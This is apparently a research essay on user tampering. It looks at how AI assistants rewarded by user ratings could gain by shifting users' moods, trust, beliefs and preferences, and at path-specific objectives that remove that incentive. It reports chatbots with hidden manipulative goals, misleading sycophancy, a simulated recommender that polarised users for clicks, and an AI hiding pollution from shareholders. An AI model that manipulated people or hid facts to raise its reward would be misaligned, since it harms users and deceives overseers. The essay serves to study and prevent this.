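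In Lison's domain, people told a small robot to walk around and carry objects. The domain had 11 user intentions, 16 dialogue acts and 2,112 states. The robot earned 6 points for carrying out the right action and lost 6 for the wrong one, so it had little to gain from changing a person's mind about which cylinder to pick up. The causal arrow from the system's message to the user's mind matters more when the reward is the user's approval and the state includes moods and opinions.

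### PUMA, a system that plans the user's next state

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a system for motivational interviewing, which is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state is the client's readiness, which has three stages. In precontemplation the client denies or plays down the problem, in contemplation they acknowledge it, and in preparation they have a concrete next step.

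PUMA keeps an estimate of the client's stage, along with a model of how counselling moves change the stage and how each stage shows in the client's replies. It gives each possible move a score, called expected free energy, and chooses the move with the lowest:

score(a) = expected uncertainty about the next state, once the reply is in + expected −log P_pref(reply)

The first term favours messages that reduce the system's uncertainty about the client's stage. The second uses P_pref, a distribution that gives high probability to the replies the designer wants, so it favours messages likely to produce those replies. Luo and colleagues describe the user model as one to be trained, but their working system instead prompts fixed language models. After each reply, one prompt is used to add, edit or delete short written rules about which move took the client from one particular stage to another.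 Another is used to choose the best next move, given what the system still has to learn and what would bring the client closer to change.

In counselling sessions labelled by stage, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time and predicted the next one 71.7% of the time. A language model given the conversation in a long prompt identified the current stage 66.7% of the time, so PUMA added little there. PUMA's accuracy in predicting the next stage rose from 61.3% in the first few turns to 75.7% after the tenth. In a second dataset of 133 real counselling transcripts, it predicted the next label correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the best long-prompt baseline. But those labels record whether clients were talking for or against change, so they describe the reply more than the state behind it.

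PUMA brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative. All the systems used the same small language model. When the researchers removed PUMA's free-energy step, the figure dropped to 62.1%. The simulated clients follow their own rules. For example, a client moves from precontemplation to contemplation once the counsellor has touched on at least 30% of the concerns in that client's profile. Luo and colleagues use the simulator to compare systems and do not treat the results as evidence of clinical benefit.

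A counsellor who helps a smoker get ready to quit is doing what the smoker came for. But the preferred outcome is a setting, and the rest of the method would work the same way if a company changed it from "ready to quit" to "ready to renew the subscription".

The uncertainty term can also create an incentive to change people. The full derivation credits a message with how much the reply will teach the system, which is the uncertainty before the reply minus the uncertainty after it. Luo and colleagues drop the first quantity because they expect it to vary little between messages. Suppose one message would reveal whether the café owner is anxious, and another would make every owner anxious. Both leave the system certain of the owner's state. The full formula credits the first message with about one bit, the information in the answer to a near-even yes-or-no question, and the second with none.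 The shortened formula rates them equally, so it rewards making people predictable as much as understanding them. PUMA's prompts don't compute the formula literally, but a system that did would have this incentive.

### Mind2Dialogue, where the designer writes the state

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, avoid having to infer the user state by inventing the user. Their simulator gives a language model a persona and a written state with three parts:

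- The running context holds unresolved goals, the history of trust and a summary of the conversation so far.
- The stable part holds values, background constraints and the user's position toward the assistant.
- The transient part holds mood, current concerns and judgements made during the turn.

"Stable" here means slow to change, and something stable can still be subject to side effects. For example, a user's attitude to the assistant may change slowly, but months of flattery could still easily shift it.

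At each turn the simulator first updates the state, then writes the user's message from it. An assistant that Wang and colleagues call the Oracle reads both the message and the state before answering. Its answer is an input to the next state update, so it can change the simulated user. The researchers then train an ordinary model, the student, to reproduce the Oracle's answers from the visible conversation alone.

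The student can't copy the Oracle exactly, because the same conversation may fit several user states. In theory, the best it can do is reproduce the mix of answers the Oracle gives for each conversation. If 56% of simulated users who sound hesitant are anxious, and the Oracle reassures anxious users and challenges calm ones, the student will learn to reassure hesitant-sounding users 56% of the time. Its behavior then reflects a rough estimate of the user's state, even though it has no built-in variable for that state.

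Training three small open models on these conversations, and on questions and answers about the simulated users, raised their scores by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on a test of whether their answers respect a user's preferences. Results on reasoning about beliefs were mixed. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 31.0% to 44.0% on a test of what a character in a story believes, whereas the Allen Institute's OLMo lost 8.2 points on it despite improving on the preference test.

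Wang and colleagues describe the fields of the state as control variables and "not measurements of a real user's mental state". Their human reviewers checked a sample of conversations for coherence, relevance and consistency with the persona and the state, and passed 98% of them. A conversation could pass all of these checks even if no real person would react as the user in it does.

### The same model can steer or protect

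A transition model can supply the baseline values for a path-specific objective. In the example above, the model predicts a 33% chance of anxiety after reassurance and 64% after a list of risks. A planner like PUMA's could choose reassurance because it is more likely to leave the user calm. A designer who doesn't want the planner to choose a message for its effect on anxiety could take the list of risks as the baseline, set the chance of anxiety at 64% for both messages, and compare them on everything else.

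Anyone who can compute the protected score can therefore plan how to change the user. One precaution is to use the transition model only during training and release the assistant without it, much as Wang and colleagues withhold the state from the student. The assistant may still learn to infer a user's state from the conversation, but it has no explicit model for testing how different messages would change that state.

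The model also has to predict reactions to messages that may be rare in the training conversations. If the logs come from a flattering assistant, for example, a candid baseline is a new policy. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common way of building simulated users fails to predict reactions to a new policy. Developers label each logged conversation with its outcome, then train a simulator to play a user whose conversation ends that way. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping assistant recommends either a product that 80% of users buy or one that 20% buy, and the logs contain equal numbers of each recommendation, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. If a new assistant always recommends the more popular product, its true success rate is 80%, but the simulator still predicts 50%.

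In the café example, a simulator that had learned from flattering logs to play "a user who ends up overconfident" would keep playing an overconfident user even with a candid assistant, so the baseline value of B would be 1 when it should be 0. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator only on traits fixed before the conversation, or on a state worked out at each turn from what has happened so far. A POMDP's state is of the second kind by construction.

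### Two turns, with a reply in between

With a second turn, the café graph looks like this, where the numbers mark the turn:

```
message 1          --> W1      --> reply 1
message 1          --> B1, E1  --> reply 1
reply 1            --> message 2
W1, message 2      --> W2      --> rating
B1, E1, message 2  --> B2, E2  --> rating
```

The first message affects reply 1, which in turn affects the second message. Reply 1 depends on the quality of the plan and on the user's overconfidence and mood, but only the plan's quality may earn reward.

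Suppose flattery puts the owner in such a good mood that they also ask the assistant to write a menu, which adds 3 points to the quality of what they get. A careless designer might protect B and E in the rating but leave the owner's actual reply in place. The flattering message would then score 4 + 3 = 7, more than the candid message's 6. The extra points look like credit for good work, but the assistant got the chance to write the menu by lifting the owner's mood.

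The designer could instead protect the reply itself by holding it at what the owner would have written after the baseline message. Flattery then scores 4 again, but useful questions lose their reward too. If the assistant asks how much the rent is, the calculation continues as if the question had not been asked, so the assistant gets no credit for using the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues' objective extends the two-run calculation to both turns. In the second run, the user receives the message under evaluation but keeps the overconfidence and mood of the baseline run throughout. The model then predicts this user's reply, the assistant's answer and the resulting rating. An owner in an ordinary mood doesn't ask for a menu, so flattery scores 4 and candour scores higher. The user still answers a good question about the rent, so asking it is still rewarded. But the user's reply in this calculation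 is hypothetical, and so is everything after it.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

Experiments on real users can be enough for a single turn because the permitted and barred paths separate at the message. Over two turns, both paths pass through the user's reply. The permitted path uses the reply the user would write to the message being evaluated, while the barred path uses the user's later mood under the baseline message, which depends on the reply they would have written to it. The score therefore depends on how the same person would have answered two different messages at the same moment.

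Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like this reply a recanting witness. A recanting witness is a variable that the action reaches by a permitted path and that leads to the outcome by both a permitted path and a barred one. They prove that when a graph contains one, even unlimited experiments on the variables in the graph cannot determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions. Experiments are enough when the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

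One example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments can't answer this question because pneumonia is a recanting witness: it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

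The proof uses two models that agree on every experiment but give different scores. In a café version, there are three equally common kinds of owner, who either ask a question after the first message or don't:

| Owner | Model 1, after candour | Model 1, after flattery | Model 2, after candour | Model 2, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | No question | Question | Question | Question |
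| Second kind | Question | No question | Question | No question |
| Third kind | Question | No question | No question | No question |

In both models, two thirds of owners ask a question after a candid first message and one third after a flattering one. An experiment that sends each message to a random half of owners can't distinguish the models, because each owner receives only one of the two messages.

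Now suppose that a question from the owner leads the assistant to another fault in the plan, which is a permitted path, and also steadies the owner's mood, which is a barred one. The owner gives a good rating if either has happened, and otherwise gives a good rating half the time. To score flattery against a candid baseline, the designer takes the first effect from the owner's reply after flattery and the second from the owner's reply after candour. In model 1, every owner asks a question in at least one case, so the score is 100%. In model 2, the third kind of owner asks in neither case, so the score is five sixths, or about 83%.

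A hidden common cause can produce the same difficulty in a single turn. For instance, tiredness might affect both an owner's final plan and their mood. Shpitser's *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the test to such cases by checking for groups of variables that are linked by hidden causes and that the action reaches by both kinds of path.

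### Assumptions that fill the gap

Avin and colleagues note that the problem disappears in linear models, where the effects along different paths add up. Conversations are unlikely to be linear, because the effect of praise or criticism depends on the user's mood.

Another option is to assume how one person's replies to the two messages are related. If the replies were independent in the café example, two ninths of owners would ask no question after either message, and the score would be about 89%. No experiment could confirm the assumption, and it isn't very plausible, because someone who asks a lot of questions after one message probably asks a lot after another.

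A more cautious designer could calculate the range of possible scores. The two models in the table give the lowest and highest possible scores for flattery, 83% and 100%. If candour scored 70%, flattery would score higher anywhere in that range. The experiments could not determine which was better if candour scored 90%. Farquhar and colleagues mention such bounds as an option in some cases.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers an action that can affect an outcome directly and through two mediators, the first of which affects the second. Without stronger assumptions, data can't identify the separate effects of the two paths that pass through the first mediator, called the recanting witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, allow the recanting witness to be hidden, as a user's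 mood would be. They measure it indirectly through two proxies, each detailed enough to distinguish its possible values. Their method recovers only the effect that goes from the action straight to the second mediator and then to the outcome, and it still needs an untestable assumption about how variables in different hypothetical worlds are related.

A user's reply wouldn't qualify as a proxy for their mood, because Wu and colleagues require that the proxies have no influence of their own on the later mediator, and the reply shapes the assistant's next message. The designer would need signals that the assistant never reacts to, such as a mood survey it doesn't see.

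A simulator gives a definite answer because it can rerun the same user with a different message. But simulators built like model 1 and model 2 would match the same experimental results and still give different answers for the score. Good predictions of real conversations are therefore not enough to show that a simulator gets the counterfactual right.

Farquhar and colleagues mostly assume that the system can observe the state. In a footnote, they extend the method to hidden states by splitting both the protected and the unprotected variables into observed and unobserved parts. The objective then has to block the paths through both parts of the protected state. For the café owner, these are the paths through the confidence they express and the confidence they feel. The assistant can no longer compute its own objective, because it can't observe the hidden parts of the state. The designer can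 compute it only if they know those parts.

In a simulator like Mind2Dialogue's, the designer knows what the user's state would have been without the assistant's influence, because the designer wrote the fields that define it. With real users, the designer has to estimate it. If the designer wrongly assumes that a user would have been cheerful, for example, the assistant still gains nothing by cheering the user up, but it may learn to write for a more cheerful person than the one it is talking to.

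## Beliefs as nodes

A node in a causal graph must have definite values, whereas a simulator can work with a written note such as "the user is warming to the plan". For a belief, the value is usually a degree of confidence in a stated proposition. One such node is the café owner's confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the café will cover its rent in the first year.

Researchers measure this kind of node by showing people a sentence and asking how likely it is to be true. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing, and a language model restated it as a sentence. The participants rated that sentence before and after talking with a chatbot that argued against the theory, and their average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The sentence often included the participant's own evidence, but confidence fell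 by at least as much, 13.3 points, when the sentence left the evidence out. The fall therefore doesn't seem to have been exaggerated by people giving up their evidence while keeping the theory.

The rating doesn't show how firmly someone holds a belief. One owner may be at 50% because they have never thought about rent, and another because they have studied the figures and found them evenly balanced. Some experiments add a second slider for how sure people are of their answer. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, and about half saw labels exposing its tactics and its goal. The labels reduced the average shift toward the chatbot's goal from 15.3 points to 3.3. But people became about 11 points surer of their answers with or without the labels, so the second slider alone would have shown no effect from the labels.

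In the café example, B is the owner's overconfidence, which is the gap between their belief and the facts. Suppose the owner is 60% confident of covering the rent and the real chance is 40%, so they are 20 points overconfident. If the assistant repairs the plan and the real chance rises to 55%, their overconfidence drops to 5 points even though their belief hasn't changed. An overconfidence node therefore needs an arrow from the quality of the plan, and someone has to estimate the real chance. A node for plain confidence needs neither, but protecting it also removes the reward for confidence that a better plan would justify.

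### Beliefs about the world, the assistant and oneself

A belief about the world, such as whether the rent is affordable, needs an arrow from the message and an arrow to whatever the user does next. The message's effect on the belief can be strong even in a single turn. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

Trust in an assistant consists of several beliefs about it, including that it knows the subject and that it means well. One of these beliefs can change more than another. The labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations but their ratings of its capability by only 0.52.

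A causal model needs an arrow from trust to beliefs about the world, because the same message tends to change a trusting user's beliefs more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. The researchers measured trust but did not assign it, so some other trait of trusting people may explain part of the difference. Messages also affect trust, so an assistant rewarded over several turns could gain by building trust early and using it later.

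Beliefs about oneself respond to flattery too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model for eight rounds. Afterwards, the flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right and trusted the model more. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people who had talked to agreeable chatbots rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. Such beliefs probably affect how people take later messages, since a café owner who feels like a good judge of business has less reason to listen to a warning.

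A graph with all three kinds of belief looks like this:

```
message, earlier trust, earlier self-belief --> belief about the world
message, earlier trust                      --> later trust
message, earlier self-belief                --> later self-belief
all three later beliefs                     --> reply, rating
```

### A true but selective answer

An assistant can mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot then showed them more sequences that obeyed the real rule. If it showed 8-10-12, the example was true but also seemed to confirm the wrong guess.

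Suppose a participant believes that the two rules are equally likely, that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two, and that the chatbot picks its examples at random from those that obey the rule. On these assumptions, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Seeing it should raise the participant's confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and a second example of the same kind should raise it to 99%. The participant has reasoned correctly from a false belief about the chatbot, which chose its examples to match the participant's guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, such examples make each person more certain without changing the share of people who hold each guess.

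In an experiment with 557 people, 29.5% of those who saw random sequences found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when the model had no instructions on how to choose examples. People who used a version told to confirm their guesses did about as badly, at 8.4%. Ordinary chatbot behaviour raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate flattery did.

A confidence node would record the rise to 99%, and a designer who protected that node would not reward the rise. But a fair sample of examples could also have produced 99%, so the node's value doesn't show whether the belief is justified. To separate the two cases, the graph would need one variable for how the assistant chose its examples and another for how the user thinks it chose them.

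### A correction that upsets the user

Say the assistant tells the café owner bluntly that the rent is unaffordable, and the owner's mood drops by three points. Two of those points come from the news and one from the tone:

```
message --> belief about the rent --> mood --> rating
message (tone)                    --> mood --> rating
```

If the designer protects only the belief, the calculation uses an owner who never learned about the rent, so the message loses one point for its tone. The message loses nothing if the designer protects only the mood. If the designer protects the belief but forgets the arrow from belief to mood, the model attributes the whole drop to the tone, and the assistant loses three points for delivering bad news.

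Some evidence suggests that the content and manner of a correction have separate effects. When Costello and colleagues presented the conversation as a debate, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.9 points, about as much as in the ordinary version. When they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. However, their experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, and calling a conversation a debate is a mild provocation compared with telling someone their business will fail.

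### A lesson that changes many beliefs at once

A lesson about commercial leases might change what the café owner believes about the rent, the café's profits, the landlord's honesty and their own judgement. Each of these beliefs is a separate proposition and so a separate node, and a school course would involve thousands. No designer could list them all, and a list would still leave out how the beliefs constrain each other.

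A café that makes a profit has covered its rent, so a consistent person can't be more confident of making a profit than of covering the rent. Suppose the owner starts out 80% confident of covering the rent and 60% confident of making a profit, and the lesson lowers these to 10% and 5%. If the designer protects only the belief about profit, the calculation requires the rating that someone 10% confident of covering the rent and 60% confident of making a profit would give. Few users have ever held that combination of beliefs, so a model's prediction of their rating is little more than a guess.

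### Are beliefs too connected to protect separately?

There is an argument that path-specific objectives will seldom work for beliefs. Its premise is that AI systems can change people's beliefs. A system whose reward depends on those beliefs therefore has an incentive to change them, even if its design stops it from tampering with its reward. To remove the incentive and still reward useful influence, a designer has to divide beliefs into a safe part and a delicate part, but beliefs are too tightly connected to be divided this way.

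The premise about incentives holds for most but not all designs. An AI system might run a company for shareholders who want only profit, but who would accept less of it if they learned how much the company pollutes. If the system judges its plans by its current goal and expects the shareholders to revise that goal, it has a reason to hide the pollution. If it instead learns its goal from what the shareholders tell it, it can get more reward by persuading them to want something easier to achieve. Neither strategy requires the system to tamper with the mechanism that calculates its reward.

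A system that plans as if its goal would never change has no such incentive, although it may behave erratically when the goal does change. Giving the system the goal that shareholders would have stated after a fixed, trusted set of questions also removes the incentive, but it requires a model of how the questions would affect their beliefs.

Developers can also collect ratings of one model's answers and use them to train a new model from scratch, so that the first model gains nothing by influencing its raters. This removes human beliefs from the causal path between the new model's messages and its reward, but it does less to fix the model's behaviour. The reward comes from a program trained to predict ratings. If raters enjoyed flattery, the program will score flattery highly, and training will still favour messages that mislead people.

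Only some tasks, such as tutoring, require a designer to divide beliefs. For those tasks, the designer might instead try to distinguish between the routes to a belief, rewarding changes that come from evidence but not from praise. This looks promising because most of the effect in the conspiracy experiments depended on facts and arguments. But the number puzzle is a serious obstacle, because the chatbot showed people only evidence and the selection of that evidence still misled them.

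Some beliefs are probably much more tightly connected than others. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) draws on psychological research showing that people's beliefs form networks of related attitudes, and looks for the same structure in language models. When one of a model's beliefs grew stronger, a related belief moved with it, while an unrelated belief stayed roughly the same. This evidence comes from language models, not people, but if people are similar, a designer mainly has to worry about links between beliefs on the same subject.

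Trust seems to be more loosely connected to beliefs about the world. People with little trust in AI still changed their minds about conspiracy theories, so there are data on users who learned something from a source they didn't trust much. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a designer can protect one belief about the café's finances while leaving another open, but a much weaker reason not to protect trust.

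### Letting people judge the intended change

People could instead judge each belief change before it happens. A model would write a short summary of how a message is meant to change the reader's beliefs, and the reader would then decide whether to take the message seriously. This assumes the summary is less persuasive than the message, which seems reasonable, since hearing that some articles have made a friend's politics more extreme doesn't usually have the same effect as reading the articles. The method would roughly double the time people spend on each message.

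The labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* are the closest thing to a test. They reduced the shift by 78%, even though people saw none until after the chatbot's third reply. The labels were accurate because the researchers made the chatbot record its tactic and hidden goal before writing each reply. When they used a language model to infer the tactics from the text alone, its labels matched those of human annotators at a rate close to chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. A summary of a message's intended effect would probably be just as unreliable unless the summarising model had access to the assistant's real plan.

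Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9, which suggests that a warning may not make people reject good arguments. But this warning disclosed only an intention to persuade, not a harmful goal, so the result doesn't show how people would treat sound advice labelled as manipulative. A summary of intended effects would also miss unintended ones, such as the owner's loss of faith in their own judgement after a lesson about leases.

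### Deception in two small games

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on two small deception games, inferring beliefs from behaviour instead of using a belief node. A player counts as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. One player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision while the other holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

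In their war game, a weak player gains by bluffing, because avoiding an attack earns 2 points and retreating, the honest move, earns only 1. A before-and-after measure can miss this deception. The player is strong 90% of the time. If it always defends, its move reveals nothing about its strength, so the opponent's confidence that it is strong stays at 90% even when a weak player has bluffed. The effect appears only in comparison with an honest weak player, whose retreat would have lowered that confidence to zero. The influence of a message on a belief node is likewise measured from the baseline, which may differ from the user's earlier belief.

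Both games had one step and a fixed opponent, and were small enough for a program to check every possible situation for deception. The more recent evidence comes from experiments with people.

### Manipulative wording and belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions the chatbot had a hidden goal that could harm or help the user, and in three it had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of shifting toward the harmful belief.

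The researchers then used published methods to score the conversations for manipulation, deception and persuasion. For eight of the nine scores, the correlation with the size of the belief change was within 0.05 of zero. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Poor labelling may partly explain these weak correlations, since two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of turns. Even so, a designer can't use a count of manipulative phrases as the value of a belief node.

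Predicting the belief directly worked better, but not very well. Four language models read each conversation and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model had a typical error of about 20 points, whereas guessing the average change for everyone would have given about 22. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

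That matters for path-specific objectives because the baseline value of a belief is also a prediction. An error of 20 points is larger than the average change, so such a model can't reliably predict what a particular user would have believed. It may do better on averages over many users, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The models' overall bias was under 3 points. But the average is useful only if the model is equally accurate for every kind of message. Three of the four models showed no detectable difference in accuracy between conditions, but Meta's Llama was less accurate when the chatbot had a harmful goal, and overestimated the change. An assistant trained against a model with such a bias could learn to exploit it.

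Participants gave their final ratings right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long the changes lasted. Some of the statements they rated were also vague. People who rate "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" may have different kinds of support in mind, and a change in how they read the sentence would look like a change of belief.

### Three domains and three countries

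Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. A third of participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them and, in half of these conversations, instructions to use manipulative tactics. The table gives the percentage of people who began on the opposite side and ended on the side being promoted:

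| Domain | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% otherwise. The difference in how many people changed sides was not statistically significant. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated negatively with belief change, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information correlated positively. A language model identified the tactics, and it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Still, two large studies with different models and methods suggest that manipulative wording does not predict well what people end up believing.

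The comparison group explains much of why the figures for health are low. The health cards were written as user reviews and persuaded more people than the policy or finance cards, so the same chatbot would have looked more influential when compared with weaker cards. An estimate of the assistant's influence therefore can't be used in a graph with a different baseline.

The experiments' measures of belief also don't quite capture confidence in a proposition. Participants rated their support for a policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Someone who moves money into the risky fund may expect it to grow faster, which is a belief, or may have become more willing to gamble, which is a preference. The table counts only people who crossed the midpoint, so it includes a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 5 to 45.

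Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to act, for example by giving up part of their payment for a donation or a supplement trial. A causal model may therefore need different numbers for different groups of users, both on the arrow from message to belief and on the arrow from belief to action.

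## Preferences as nodes

A preference node records how the user values different outcomes, such as a safe return and a risky one. Two café owners could agree on every fact about rent and profit and still choose different plans, because one would work every evening for more money and the other wouldn't. The node's value is usually a set of weights, such as how much income an owner would give up for a free evening. The reward calculation uses these weights to work out how much better one plan is than another, which a simple ranking doesn't show.

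### Values, goals and passing wants

Some preferences last much longer than others. The café owner may have valued independence for decades, aimed since January to open by spring, and wanted lunch for the past twenty minutes. It makes sense to give these separate nodes, because an assistant can change them to very different degrees and a designer has different reasons to protect each one.

People seem to hold some general preferences for years. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own old answer, and someone can keep a principle while their particular choices change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's answers over several sessions and trained models to predict them. The models made significantly more errors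 for people whose preferences were unstable.

Passing wants look like preferences in the data. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for learning preferences from behaviour may take clicks on clickbait as evidence that people like it, or conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. When someone who likes breakfast refuses a second one, Carroll and colleagues would generally not count this as a change of preference, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate all such factors from what a person really prefers.

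Merging these preferences into one protected node causes problems. If the owner is hungry and wants short answers when the conversation starts, and the designer freezes the node then, training will favour short answers all afternoon.

### Moving the standard

In the café example, a better mood adds points to the rating, while a change in preference alters how many points everything else is worth. The assistant can influence the owner's preferences, which are also the standard by which the owner judges its work.

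The original café graph hid this. It had a node W for the quality of the plan but didn't specify whose idea of quality. With the owner's wants included, that part of the graph becomes:

```
message                --> plan
message                --> owner's wants
plan, owner's wants    --> W --> rating
```

Suppose the owner wants a café with a kitchen and thirty seats. The candid message fixes the owner's plan for the café. Another message persuades the owner that a coffee kiosk would be enough, and includes a hasty plan for one. Neither message affects the owner's mood or overconfidence.

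| Judged by | Café plan, after the candid message | Kiosk plan, after the persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Original wants | 6 | 3 |
| New wants | 4 | 7 |

The candid message doesn't change the owner's preferences and gets a rating of 6. The persuasive message gets a 7 because it has made the owner want a kiosk by the time they rate the plan. Training on ratings therefore favours persuasion, even though the kiosk plan is worth only 3 by the owner's original preferences. Protecting mood and overconfidence doesn't change this. If the designer also protects the owner's preferences, the kiosk plan scores 3 and training favours the candid message. If the graph has no node for preferences, the designer would attribute the whole 7 to plan quality, the only thing they were willing to reward.

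Asking the owner afterwards wouldn't reveal a problem either, because they now prefer the kiosk by 7 to 4 and would honestly say so. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up eating badly but feeling content.

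### When the new wants are better

In a second version of the story, all the numbers are the same, but the owner wanted a big café mainly to impress a former boss. The assistant asks what an ordinary week would look like, and the owner realises that they would rather be at home when their children finish school. A kiosk suits that life much better. A year later the owner is still glad about the change and a little embarrassed by the old plan.

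With the owner's wants protected, the kiosk plan again scores 3 and the café plan 6. The result is the same as before, but this time the objective gives no reward for a question that helped the owner a lot.

Carroll and colleagues use two cases to show that payoffs alone can't determine whether it is acceptable to change someone's preferences. In the first, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the second, Diana is scrolling on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more, even when she is tired. In both cases, the original person gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to the intervention, while the changed person gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the intervention. Most people would object to what happens to Bob and many would approve of what happens to Diana, but a rule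 based only on these payoffs has to treat the two cases alike.

Later endorsement doesn't distinguish the cases, because Bob endorses his conversion after it happens. As a stricter test, we might ask people whether they still endorse the change after they have spent some time away from the system and been told exactly how it influenced them. I expect Diana would pass more often than Bob, but the test still relies on the judgement of the person the system has changed.

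### Rewarding the original user's clicks

The frozen-preference design of Everitt and colleagues, which rewards a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, sidesteps these judgements by making the user's original opinions the standard throughout. The predictions come from a model of those opinions that the designer trains and then freezes:

```
original opinions          --> frozen model of opinions
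posts, frozen model        --> predicted clicks (the reward)
posts, original opinions   --> influenced opinions
```

No arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so making the user angrier does not increase the reward. The recommender is still rewarded for finding posts that the user would like given their original opinions. This guarantee depends on the graph being right, and a later paper, *Discovering Agents*, disputes that it is.

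Whether the recommender has an incentive to change the user's preferences also depends on how the designer trains the model. Everitt and colleagues stress that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effect of posts the user has read since. Suppose a user would at first click on 20% of angry political posts, but on 40% after a week of reading them. A model trained on logs from the whole week might predict 30%, which already rewards the recommender too much for showing angry posts. If the model also takes the user's reading history as an input, it will predict 20% at the start and 40% after a week of angry posts, which fully restores the incentive.

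Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time. This is practical for news articles but harder for conversations, because the tenth reply seldom makes sense to someone who hasn't read the first nine.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that a frozen model goes out of date. A user may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and a system that kept treating them as uninterested would serve them badly. Retraining the model every month would capture the new interest, but also any changes the recommender had caused. To separate the two, the designer needs to know how the user would have changed without the recommender, which again requires choosing a baseline.

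### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans also demonstrated what they call user tampering, in which a recommender changes its users' preferences to earn more reward later. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They built the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more partisan. The recommender learned to work out a user's politics, then show them articles from the other side, which they rarely clicked. In the second half of the session, it showed them articles from their own side, which by then got more clicks. It did not do this with centrists, on whom it wouldn't have worked.

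The result shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy when one exists. It provides little evidence about how often one exists on real platforms, since the researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves. A crude alternative that mostly chose whichever source had done best so far received similar rewards, so the tampering gave little advantage.

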